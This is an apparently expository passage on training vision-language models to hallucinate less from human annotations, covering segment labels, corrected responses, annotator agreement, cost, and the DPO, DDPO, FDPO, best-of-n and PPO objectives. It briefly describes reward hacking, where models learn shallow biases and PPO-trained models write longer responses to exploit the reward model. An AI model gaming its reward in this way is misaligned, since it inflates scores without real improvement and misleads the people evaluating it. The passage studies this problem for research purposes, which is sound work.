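Gunjal and colleagues built M-HalDetect by having people label the parts of 16,000 image descriptions. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 images. The images came from COCO's validation set, to reduce the risk that a model would repeat text it had memorised from the training set. The researchers first used prompts that InstructBLIP had seen in training, but the responses were rather similar, so they added their own prompts.

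Annotators could give each part of a sentence one of four labels:

- **Accurate** means that the objects are in the image and that their descriptions and relationships are right.
- **Inaccurate** means that an object is missing from the image or that its description is wrong. The label also covers implausible interpretations.
- **Analysis** is for plausible interpretations that the image alone can't settle.
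- **Unsure** is a last resort for parts that fit none of the other labels.

If response A had ended with "She is enjoying a quiet afternoon", that sentence would be labeled Analysis. The phrase "her dog's leash" is harder to label because the image shows the leash but not the dog, and the leash might belong to someone else's dog. One annotator might reasonably choose Accurate and another Unsure.

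Gunjal and colleagues had ten annotators use a labelling tool from the company Scale AI. To qualify, the annotators had to complete a training course and label at least 85% of the example tasks correctly.

Annotators could also skip a few words if a sentence had too many parts to label, and unmarked words counted as Accurate. This saved time on phrases such as "The image features", but the data don't distinguish statements that someone checked from errors that someone missed. If an annotator misses "in front of her" in response A, those words enter the dataset as Accurate. That could harm training, because Gunjal and colleagues' method makes parts labeled accurate more likely and parts labeled inaccurate less likely.

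The size of the labelled unit matters too. For one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues converted the labels to whole sentences and counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was Inaccurate or Unsure. Both sentences of response A would then count as inaccurate, including the correct statement that a woman sits on a park bench. They found that few sentences in their data were only partly inaccurate, so the conversion probably distorted their labels less than it would distort those of response A.

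### Rewriting the wrong words

Yu and colleagues objected that M-HalDetect's labels mark errors but do not show what the model should have written instead. Rankings have the same limitation. If two responses both misread a clock, choosing the better one doesn't give the right time. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues therefore asked annotators to correct the wrong segments and leave the rest of the response unchanged.

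Annotators corrected Muffin's responses to about 1,400 prompts. Some prompts came from an existing set of instruction data, and GPT-4 wrote others that requested descriptions, such as "Describe the key features of the image in great detail." The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about one correction for every 24 words. Requests for great detail are good for collecting errors because they push the model to describe things it can barely detect, but they are less representative of the short questions people often ask about pictures.

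The dataset contains about 3,700 corrected segments. The shares of error types given earlier imply that about 1,500 corrections involve objects and only about 200 involve actions. A model trained on these data is therefore given far more examples of invented objects than of invented actions.

### Why a small edit might be better than a ranking

Yu and colleagues' main argument for corrections is about what a model can learn from the difference between a better response and a worse one. They call this difference $Y$ and divide it into three parts:

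$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is what people really prefer, such as leaving out a bicycle that isn't there. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features such as particular words that happen to be more common in the preferred responses but aren't why people preferred them. $Y_n$ is noise from the many ways of wording the same thing.

Training should teach the model only $Y_p$. If the model learns $Y_s$, it can get a high reward without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. $Y_n$ does not push the model in a wrong direction, but it makes the real preference harder to find, so the model needs more examples.

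Responses A and B differ in all three ways. B has fewer errors, which is the real reason to prefer it. It is also nine words shorter. If short responses often win because they have less room for errors, a model could learn to favor short responses for their own sake. Whether the man stands "next to her" or "beside her" is only a matter of wording. A single label for the whole response doesn't directly indicate which of these differences mattered.

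The rewritten version of A keeps most of the original words, so the improvement must come from the parts that changed, almost all of which were errors. This also makes the annotator's job clearer, because they can correct an invented man, a wrong coat colour and a wrong number of ducks without having to make the difficult judgement of whether the first error is worse than the other two together.

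Sun and colleagues' experience supports the worry about shallow bias. They found that models trained on comparisons tended to write longer responses, which contained more hallucinations. They thought the model had learned to get high scores from the reward model by writing more, so they added a penalty for length. This bias favoured long responses, whereas responses A and B might suggest the opposite, so it is hard to predict which superficial feature a model will pick up.

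Yu and colleagues use the equation to organise their argument and do not estimate the size of any of its three parts. They claim that corrections exclude both shallow bias and wording noise. This seems mostly right for wording noise, since the annotator keeps most of the original text. Whether corrections exclude shallow bias depends on how annotators edit the text.

### Edits that make a response shorter or vaguer

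An annotator in a hurry might correct response A like this:

> A woman in a coat sits on a park bench with a book and a leash. Some ducks swim on a pond.

This correction also has no errors, but it has 22 words, compared with 36 in the original and 34 in the careful correction, and it no longer mentions any colour, number or position. If many annotators edited like this, a model could learn from their corrections to leave such details out, whether or not it could see them. Counting the remaining errors would not reveal this shallow bias, because both corrections have none.

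Even careful annotators will shorten some responses. When the model has invented an object, there is often nothing to put in its place, so the annotator deletes it. Yu and colleagues found more object errors than any other type. They report the average response length only after correction, so it isn't clear how much shorter the responses became.

Human-written text can also be recognisable by its wording alone. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected responses from five vision-language models and had people write others with deliberate hallucinations. They trained a simple classifier to identify the source of each response from sequences of letters and words alone. Its F1 for the human-written responses was between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the language. If a simple classifier can find such patterns, a large model can probably learn them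 too. However, the people in this study wrote whole responses, and a correction of a few words contains much less human wording. The classifier also recognised one of the models, Qwen3-VL, about as well as the people.

Another limitation of a correction that only fixes errors is that it never rewards the model for mentioning more. Neither response A nor its correction mentions the handbag by the woman's feet, so the pair gives the model no reason to mention it next time. Rankings can reward detail to some extent, because Sun and colleagues' instructions tell annotators to choose the more helpful response when both are free of hallucinations, and that may be the more detailed one.

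Annotators could mark omissions as well as errors. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), ten annotators checked written answers against a set of arguments the answers were supposed to cover. They agreed more about omissions than about hallucinations, and having the arguments in front of them must have helped. For a photograph, someone would first have to list everything visible, as AMBER's annotators did, and then decide what was worth mentioning.

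### Errors that annotators miss

Yu and colleagues describe the corrected responses as "factually optimal", which assumes that annotators find every error and don't introduce new ones. Suppose the annotator of response A corrects everything except the position of the pond. The words "in front of her" then appear in both versions, so the pair neither discourages the error nor clearly rewards it. In this respect rewriting is safer than M-HalDetect's rule, which counts a missed error as accurate text.

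Mickus and colleagues' data suggest that people miss errors. Their writers put a chosen type of error into each response, and separate annotators marked the hallucinations. Some annotators marked nothing in a response that contained a deliberate error. Mickus and colleagues attribute this partly to disagreement about what counts as a hallucination and partly to errors too subtle to expect annotators to notice.

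In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) list three ways a rewritten response can fail. It can keep the original hallucination, add a new one or lose useful information. They had two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, check 8,386 existing pairs, and accepted a pair if either model approved it. They rejected 568 pairs (6.8%) when the models had only written criteria, and 1,254 (15.0%) when the models also had two examples of how to apply the criteria.

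The figures don't show how often human annotators fail, because an AI model wrote the corrections in these pairs. They are also an unreliable measure of the AI corrections, because a change in the judges' instructions more than doubled the number of rejections and no person checked the decisions. The same three kinds of failure can occur in human corrections, and a second annotator could look for them.

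### How much annotators agree

Two people marking the same response may agree that it contains an error but disagree about which words are wrong. In an example from Mickus and colleagues' dataset, someone asked a model, in French, what the black sheep in a picture was doing, and the model answered that it was grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer passages, and the third marked the entire response. For each pair of annotators, the text that both marked made up between 54% and 66% of the text that at least one of them marked.

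Papers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Models See Hallucinations* (2023) is the study closest to image description. In it, three graduate students labelled video captions at three levels of detail. The other figures in the table are for text. *FaithBench* (2024) covers summaries and includes labels for borderline cases. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), annotators marked the smallest pieces of text that had to change to make a response correct, which is close to what someone does before rewriting.

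| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Models See Hallucinations*, ActivityNet videos | paragraphs | 0.74 |
| | sentences | 0.65 |
| | words | 0.56 |
| *Models See Hallucinations*, YouCook2 videos | paragraphs | 0.78 |
| | sentences | 0.77 |
| | words | 0.69 |
| *FaithBench* | summaries, clear cases only | 0.75 |
| | summaries, with borderline cases as a separate class | 0.58 |
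| *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* | whether an answer has a hallucination | 0.60 |
| | whether an answer has an omission | 0.73 |
| *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* | whether a response has a hallucination, three tasks | 0.39 to 0.55 |

Differences between rows from different studies don't mean much, because the tasks and measures differ. Within the video study, annotators agreed less as the units became smaller. This is a problem for Yu and colleagues' claim that corrections are clearer for annotators than rankings. People disagree more about exactly which words are wrong than about whether a paragraph contains an error, although correcting an error may still be easier than weighing it against other errors. None of these studies tested the claim directly by comparing rankings with corrections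 of the same responses.

Even researchers who know the task well can disagree with the official labels. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), members of a team competing to find hallucinated words in text labelled the English validation data by hand. Their overlap with the organisers' labels averaged 0.43, and the best person scored 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the team's best automatic system. The team suspected that they had followed different guidelines from the original annotators and lacked the reference texts needed to check some claims.

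Guidelines also make a large difference for images. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark any claim that the image couldn't confirm, but not expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". By that rule, "her dog's leash" is arguably a hallucination, while "what looks like a dog's leash" is fine. Under M-HalDetect's rules, an annotator could instead label a plausible guess as "Analysis".

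Their annotators also often confused invented objects with real objects described wrongly. If a model calls a van a bus, for example, an annotator could mark it as inventing a bus or as misdescribing a van. The same confusion could affect the shares of error types in Yu and colleagues' data. Agreement was highest on responses that people had written to contain a particular type of error, and lowest on randomly chosen model responses, which are closer to what annotators see when they correct a model's ordinary output.

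The available accounts of this section's three main datasets give little information about how often annotators agreed. Sun and colleagues describe their instructions in detail but give no agreement figure alongside them. The conference version of Gunjal and colleagues' paper gives the score annotators needed to qualify, but not how often qualified annotators agreed. Four of RLHF-V's authors oversaw its annotation, and their description gives neither the number of annotators nor a measure of agreement. Agreement is also harder to define when annotators rewrite text, because "a grey coat" and "a coat" are both valid corrections of "a red coat".

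### Cost and time

Sun and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. Neither Gunjal and colleagues' conference paper nor Yu and colleagues' description of their data collection gives a cost or time per item. Yu and colleagues call their method efficient because it needs fewer annotated responses, but that does not necessarily mean less money or fewer hours of work, since correcting a 64-word description surely takes longer than choosing between two responses.

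A budget of $3,000 for 1,400 corrections allows $2.14 for each. At $15 an hour, that would pay for about eight and a half minutes per response, ignoring fees and the cost of checking the work. This seems enough time to correct two or three errors, so the corrections may well have been cheaper in total, though that is a guess. If several people had to check each response, the advantage could disappear.

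The study of written answers on controversial topics gives more complete figures for the cost of marking. The researchers paid a company $49 an hour for 25 hours of work. Five annotators judged each of 274 answers, for a total of 1,370 judgments. If all the paid time went into these, each judgment took about 66 seconds and cost about 89 cents. Annotators only had to decide whether an answer contained a hallucination or an omission, not find the exact words.

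Mickus and colleagues recruited 12 annotators for each of four languages, mostly university students, and paid them about €15 an hour. Three annotators labelled each of the 20,000 responses, and each annotator labelled about 1,250 over a month. They don't report the hours worked, so the cost per response can't be calculated.

### Newer datasets

SHEEP, a dataset by Mickus and colleagues, is a recent large collection of human labels for this kind of error. It covers Chinese, English, French and Italian, and most of its responses come from newer models such as Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL. It was made to test hallucination detectors, so annotators marked the errors without correcting them. Someone would have to rewrite the marked words to turn it into a dataset like RLHF-V's.

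When Mickus and colleagues chose responses at random, most annotations marked no errors, even though one of their two sources of questions was designed to provoke hallucinations. Annotators may therefore have to read several responses from newer models to find one that needs correcting. Using Gemma 3 to pick out likely errors did not solve this, because it flagged many responses in which people found nothing wrong and missed many errors that people found.

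Other recent datasets get their pairs without having people rewrite each response. *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) starts from a model's responses to images in Visual Genome, a dataset that already has detailed annotations. Each item includes the hallucinated segment, its corrected version and the object in the image that triggered the error. The correction still changes only the wrong words, and the object shows which part of the image the model should have attended to.

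In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), the researchers made each pair of responses by giving a model a correct hint about which objects were in the image to get a good response, and an incorrect hint to get a bad one. The dataset has 27,400 images and more than 100,000 queries for each of two models, about 70 times the number of prompts Yu and colleagues had. But a hint about whether an object is present has little effect on how the model describes colours or other attributes, so the pairs were not very varied, and the researchers had to add a step in which a model changed the answers.

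## How corrections are turned into a training signal

The simplest way to use a corrected response is to train the model to imitate it, as in instruction tuning, but this uses only the corrected version. If an annotator changes "a red coat" to "a grey coat", training raises the probability of "grey" just as it does for "coat". It lowers the probability of "red" only because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one.

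Sun and colleagues used their reward model to remove between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's instruction data and trained a model on what was left. Its results on POPE and MMHal-Bench hardly changed. They suggest this may be because the model got no negative feedback about its own hallucinations, but they also suspect that the reward model was too weak to choose the right data.

Preference training uses both versions and makes the corrected response more likely relative to the original. Most methods start from the goal of earning a high reward without moving far from the original model.

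### Staying close to the reference model

Let $x$ stand for the image and prompt together and $y$ for a response. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good the response is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to limit how far the model can move when it is trained to increase the reward. A reward learned from human judgments is only reliable for text similar to what people judged, and an unrestricted model may give the same high-reward answer again and again.

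Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, taken over responses sampled from the model in training. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

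Suppose the only open question is the colour of the coat, and the reference model gives "grey" and "red" a probability of 50% each. If training raises "grey" to 90%, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.37, and at 100% it is 0.69. If the reference model had given "grey" only 1%, raising it to 100% would give a divergence of 4.6, so larger changes are penalised more heavily.

If "grey" gets a reward of 1 and "red" gets 0, the best compromise for the 50–50 model with $\beta=0.5$ is to say "grey" 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it is more than 99.9%. But if the reference model says "grey" only 10% of the time, the best compromise with $\beta=0.5$ is 45%, so the penalty that preserves the model's fluent writing also preserves its confident mistakes.

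### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Reinforcement learning can optimize for this goal directly, but it needs a separate reward model and a lot of newly generated text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes for the same goal using only a fixed set of preference pairs.

The derivation begins by asking which model would be the best compromise for a given reward. The answer is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

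This formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the coat example, the factor for "grey" is $e^{1/0.5}\approx 7.4$ and the factor for "red" is 1, so "grey" gets a probability of $7.4/8.4$, or 88%. The formula gives the best compromise because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is largest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

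Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

This formula can't be used on its own, because calculating $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response. However, preference data only involve differences between rewards. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of how people choose between two options, assumes that someone prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt about the same image, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels.

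The last step is to replace the unknown best model $\pi^*$ with the model in training and choose its weights so that the observed preferences become as likely as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For corrections, $y_w$ is the corrected response and $y_l$ is the original. The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the model has become to give a response since training began, and $\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$ is the margin. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The loss falls as the corrected response gains probability relative to the original.

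The update from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly therefore have more influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's writing can degenerate.

The loss has no separate KL term. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. It is fairly soft when every pair has one fixed label, as corrections do, because a wider margin always lowers the loss a little further. In practice, how far the model moves from the reference model also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

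The original method assumes that both responses come from the reference model and that a person then chooses between them. With corrections, the annotator writes part of the better response, so there is no choice of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes. The loss still separates the two versions, but the theory fits corrections less well than it fits rankings.

### Giving corrected words more weight

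A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and plain DPO treats all of them equally. Yu and colleagues argue that the corrected segments reveal human judgment more directly than the unchanged ones and should count for more. Their variant, dense direct preference optimization or DDPO, replaces the sum with a weighted average:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma\,|y_c|.$$

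Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens. In the corrected response, $y_c$ contains the corrected tokens, and in the original response it contains the wrong tokens that the annotator replaced. Each token in $y_c$ counts $\gamma$ times as much as an unchanged one. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

If a response has 20 unchanged tokens and 2 corrected ones, equal weighting gives the corrected tokens 2/22 of the total weight, or 9%. With $\gamma=5$ they have 10/30, or 33%. These shares are close to those for a typical response in the RLHF-V data. The average response has 2.65 corrected segments, and if each were two words long, their share of the weight would rise from 8% to 31%.

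Dividing by $N$ is meant to stop longer responses from getting higher scores and larger rewards just because they have more tokens whose probabilities can change during training.

Yu and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=5$. They trained all of the model's parameters for 7 epochs (passes through the data) on about 1,400 pairs, with 32 pairs per update and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Training took roughly 300 updates and less than an hour on eight A100 data-centre GPUs.

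DDPO loses some of DPO's theoretical justification. The weighted average is no longer the log-probability of a response, so the argument that links the loss to the best compromise between reward and KL divergence doesn't apply. A response's reward also depends on which words the annotator changed, so the same response could get a different reward in another pair. DDPO may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

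### One pair from start to finish

The following description of the park bench has 22 words, two of them wrong:

> A woman in a **red** coat sits on a park bench while **three** ducks swim on a small pond just behind her.

An annotator changes "red" to "grey" and "three" to "two". For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token. Suppose that after some training, "grey" is 1.8 times as likely as under the reference model and "two" is 1.5 times as likely. The probability of "red" has fallen to 45% of its value under the reference model, and that of "three" to 55%. The probabilities of the words shared by both versions have also changed slightly. The table sums the logarithms of these changes for each group of words.

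| Words | Number of words | Corrected response | Original response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words before the first edit ("A woman in a") | 4 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Edited words | 2 | +1.00 | −1.40 |
| Shared words after the first edit | 16 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Plain DPO: sum** | 22 | **+1.00** | **−1.60** |
| **DDPO: weighted sum divided by 30** | 22 | **+0.167** | **−0.240** |

For plain DPO, the margin is $0.5\times(1.00+1.60)=1.30$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.30)=0.24$. For DDPO, the weighted sum for the corrected response is $-0.10+5\times1.00+0.10=5.00$, and dividing by 30 gives 0.167. The same calculation gives −0.240 for the original response. The margin is $0.5\times0.407=0.20$, and the loss is 0.60.

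Because the model is the same in both calculations, DDPO's higher loss means that it would still update the model more strongly, not that it has learned less. Its update weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, is 0.45, compared with 0.21 for plain DPO.

Dividing by $N$ causes this difference and makes the two values of $\beta$ hard to compare. If the shared words contribute nothing, the odds of the right word over the wrong one must rise at each edit by a factor of 3.7 to reach a margin of 1.30 under plain DPO, and by a factor of about 2,400 under DDPO. A $\beta$ of 0.5 therefore lets the model move much further from its reference under DDPO than under plain DPO. The low learning rate and the small number of updates probably did more than $\beta$ to keep Yu and colleagues' model near its starting point.

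Setting $\gamma=1$ doesn't turn DDPO back into standard DPO, because the division remains. Comparing DDPO with standard DPO therefore tests the combined effect of the extra weight and the division.

### Which words cancel out

The words "A woman in a" have no effect on the plain DPO loss. They come before the first edit, so they have the same context and the same probabilities in both responses, and their contributions to the margin cancel.

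The shared words after the first edit don't cancel in this way, because the text before them differs. The model predicts "coat" after "A woman in a grey" in the corrected response and after "A woman in a red" in the original. Training can change these predictions separately, so the model can lower its loss slightly by making "coat sits on a park bench" less likely after "red", which doesn't help it identify the right colour.

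The 9% and 33% shares given earlier measure how much the corrected words count in each response's score. Those words count for more in the difference between the scores. In the worked example, they provide 92% of that difference under plain DPO and 98% under DDPO, though the exact figures depend on the invented numbers. In a long response with an early edit, dozens of later words could each shift the difference a little and together account for more of it, so the extra weight should be most useful there.

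*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in text-only models that turn documents into structured records. The better and worse records in each pair share nearly all their punctuation and field names and differ in a few important labels. They argue that plain DPO spreads its updates over tokens that don't matter, which they call gradient dilution.

Fodeh and colleagues also describe a second problem, in which the better response's key words become less likely during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses. If the probability of the correct word "grey" halves while that of the incorrect word "red" falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the margin between them still grows. The risk is greatest for corrected words that the model would rarely have written itself. To prevent this drop in probability, they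 add a term that directly rewards the model for preferred tokens in which it has little confidence.

Another solution is to score only the edit. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), also about text, gives a version of DPO that compares the replacement words with the original words, given the text before the error. For the first edit in the example, the loss would depend only on "grey" and "red" and would equal 0.40. The paper's main method uses only an imitation loss on the replacement, and the paper leaves a systematic comparison with DPO to future work, so it doesn't show how much the negative half of the signal adds.

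Under DDPO, even the words before the first edit may not cancel. They cancelled in the example because both responses had two edited words and so the same $N$. Suppose an annotator instead deletes "and a bicycle leans against the bench" from the end of a response and leaves the other 20 words alone. $N$ is then 20 for the corrected response and $20+5\times7=55$ for the original, so each shared word has a weight of 1/20 in the corrected response and 1/55 in the original.

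This doesn't affect the first loss value, because none of the probabilities has changed yet. But the first update makes the shared words more likely, since they count almost three times as much in the corrected response as in the original. After that, changes in their probabilities also affect the loss. Making the shared words more likely is fairly harmless if they are accurate. If the correction were longer than the original, though, the update would make accurate words less likely.

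Deletions also affect where a response stops. Training data normally include an end-of-response marker. In the bicycle example, the corrected version has that marker where the original continues with "and", so training on the pair with either plain DPO or DDPO teaches the model to stop earlier as well as not to invent the bicycle.

*DCRM* (2025) measures how many of the differences between two paired responses are worth learning. It compares the gap in their rewards with two distances: the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores high if the reward gap is large and the distances are small.

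Human corrections keep the first distance small by design. The red-and-grey pair, for example, needs only two edits. The second distance may still be large. If the reference model gave "red" a probability of 60% and "grey" 1%, that single change would create a log-probability gap of 4.1, which could be larger than the gap between two responses with quite different wording.

### Learning from marked segments without pairs

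M-HalDetect has labelled segments but no corrected responses, so Gunjal and colleagues needed a loss that works without pairs. They call it fine-grained direct preference optimization, or FDPO. For each labelled segment $s$, it compares the trained model with the reference model:

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta r) & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate,}\\ -\log\sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate.}\end{cases}$$

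Here $x$ includes the image, the prompt and everything in the response before the segment. Minimizing the loss makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. The loss excludes neutral segments. In the worked example, "red" has a log-ratio of −0.80, so if $\beta$ is 0.5, its loss is 0.51, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

Gunjal and colleagues also used $\beta=0.5$ and trained for up to 5 epochs. They updated only the part of InstructBLIP that extracts information from the image and the final layer, which produces words. The segments don't overlap, so one pass through a response gives the losses for all of them.

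FDPO uses DPO's formula but not its full derivation. In DPO, the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because it occurs in both responses. FDPO looks at one segment at a time, so the term does not cancel, and the loss leaves it out. This loss trains the model to give each accurate segment a higher probability than the reference model does, and each inaccurate segment a lower one.

FDPO never shows the model the right answer, so it is open to the objection that Yu and colleagues raise against M-HalDetect's labels. Suppose a coat is grey, but the model gives it a 60% chance of being red, 20% blue, 10% grey and 10% some other colour. If training lowers "red" to 20% and the other colours grow in proportion, "blue" rises to 40% and "grey" to only 20%. The model is now most likely to say "blue", which is also wrong. A correction would have raised "grey" directly.

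This objection is strong for colours, numbers and positions, where another word has to replace the wrong one. It is weaker for invented objects. If there is no bicycle in the image, the model can write about something else or stop, without finding a replacement for "bicycle".

The training signal can also disrupt when a model stops writing. Gunjal and colleagues tried two versions of FDPO, one that ignored segments labelled Analysis and one that treated them as inaccurate. The second version failed to reduce hallucinations. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of interpretation. Making that sentence less likely may also make the model less likely to stop, so it keeps writing after it has described what it can accurately.

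### Reward models and choosing the best response

A different approach is to train a second model to recognise hallucinations. Gunjal and colleagues replaced the final layer of InstructBLIP with a classifier. The resulting model takes an image and a description and, at the end of each sentence, estimates whether the sentence is accurate. One version had two classes, accurate and inaccurate, and another added analysis as a third.

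The two-class version classified 79% of the sentences in the development set correctly, and the three-class version 71%. Most of that gap comes from the difficulty of telling accurate sentences from analysis. When Gunjal and colleagues merged those two classes, the three-class version did about as well as the two-class version. Classifiers for smaller segments were more accurate, at 84% and 77%, but they couldn't score new responses unless people first marked where each segment began and ended.

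To score a whole response with $m$ sentences, Gunjal and colleagues average the negative log-probability that each sentence is free of hallucination:

$$\text{score}(y)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(\text{sentence } j \text{ has no hallucination}).$$

Lower scores are better. A response with two sentences, one with a 90% chance of being clean and the other with a 50% chance, scores $(0.11+0.69)/2=0.40$.

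The reward model can then improve the output without further training of the vision-language model. The vision-language model writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the best score. This is best-of-$n$ selection, which Gunjal and colleagues call rejection sampling and tested with $n=16$ and $n=64$. Selecting from 64 responses can make a given response at most 64 times as likely as before, which limits how far the output can drift from the model's usual responses.

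The method still depends on which descriptions the reward model scores highly. The two-class version gave very high scores to subjective analysis, probably because recognising a vague interpretation as harmless is easier than checking a factual claim. Selecting by those scores would favour descriptions full of remarks about atmosphere, so Gunjal and colleagues used the three-class version.

Averaging over sentences creates another weakness. A response with one sentence that has a 10% chance of being clean and one that has a 95% chance scores 1.18. Adding three more sentences with a 95% chance improves the score to 0.50, although the likely error remains. Larger values of $n$ also give the reward model more chances to pick a response whose errors it has missed, but Gunjal and colleagues' human evaluation showed no sign of this for $n$ up to 64.

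### Reward models with reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues used their reward model to train LLaVA-RLHF, not to choose among its responses. The reward model is a version of LLaVA trained on human rankings with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which is based on the same Bradley–Terry formula that DPO uses.

They then trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. A third network, the value model, predicts the score. PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if it does better than predicted and less likely if it does worse.

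This form of reinforcement learning requires four models: the one being trained, its original version, the reward model and the value model. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using reward and value models of 13 billion parameters each. To fit all four on one GPU, they used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training took about 500 steps with 512 newly generated responses each, or roughly 256,000 in total.

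They set the KL coefficient to 0.1, which isn't comparable with Yu and colleagues' 0.5 because the rewards are on different scales. The KL penalty wasn't enough to stop the model from increasing its reward by writing longer responses, so they added a length penalty that depended on the type of question. Each additional 100 tokens lowered the reward by about 4.5 points for a detailed description and 1.1 points for a general answer, but raised it by about 0.3 points for a complex reasoning question. An unfinished response lost 8 points, and a correct answer to a question with a fixed answer gained 2. Someone has to choose all these values and may have to adjust them for a new model.

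### How the methods compare

| Method | Human feedback | Models needed in training | Extra cost in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and DDPO | original and corrected responses | model and reference model | none | learns only from a fixed set of pairs |
| FDPO | labelled segments | model and reference model | none | never sees the right answer |
| Best-of-$n$ | labelled segments, merged into sentences | reward model | $n$ responses for every answer | slow, and repeats the reward model's mistakes |
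| PPO | ranked responses | model, reference model, reward model and value model | none | can exploit the reward model |

DPO and DDPO take little compute mainly because they train on fixed text. Yu and colleagues' model processed about 1,400 pairs seven times, or some 20,000 responses, and didn't have to generate any of them. Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time, whereas it can score all the tokens of an existing response at once. The reference model's probabilities don't change either, so a program can calculate and store them before training.

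DPO's reliance on fixed text is also a limitation, because it can only use errors that the model made before training began. PPO gives the model feedback on what it writes during training, including new kinds of error. Gunjal and colleagues similarly point out that best-of-$n$ selection can choose from anything the model might write, while FDPO only learns from the responses in its dataset. But they call selection prohibitively slow for real use, since generating 64 candidates takes 64 times as long as generating one.

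PPO did not outperform DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, although its access to new responses should in theory be an advantage. When models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. These were text models with no more than 6 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about image descriptions.

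The reward model's quality matters more for images than this comparison suggests. A reward model built from a vision-language model may make the same visual errors as the model it scores. If neither model can distinguish a grey coat from a red one, PPO and best-of-$n$ cannot detect the mistake. A correction adds information from a person who looked at the picture.

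## What training on human corrections achieved

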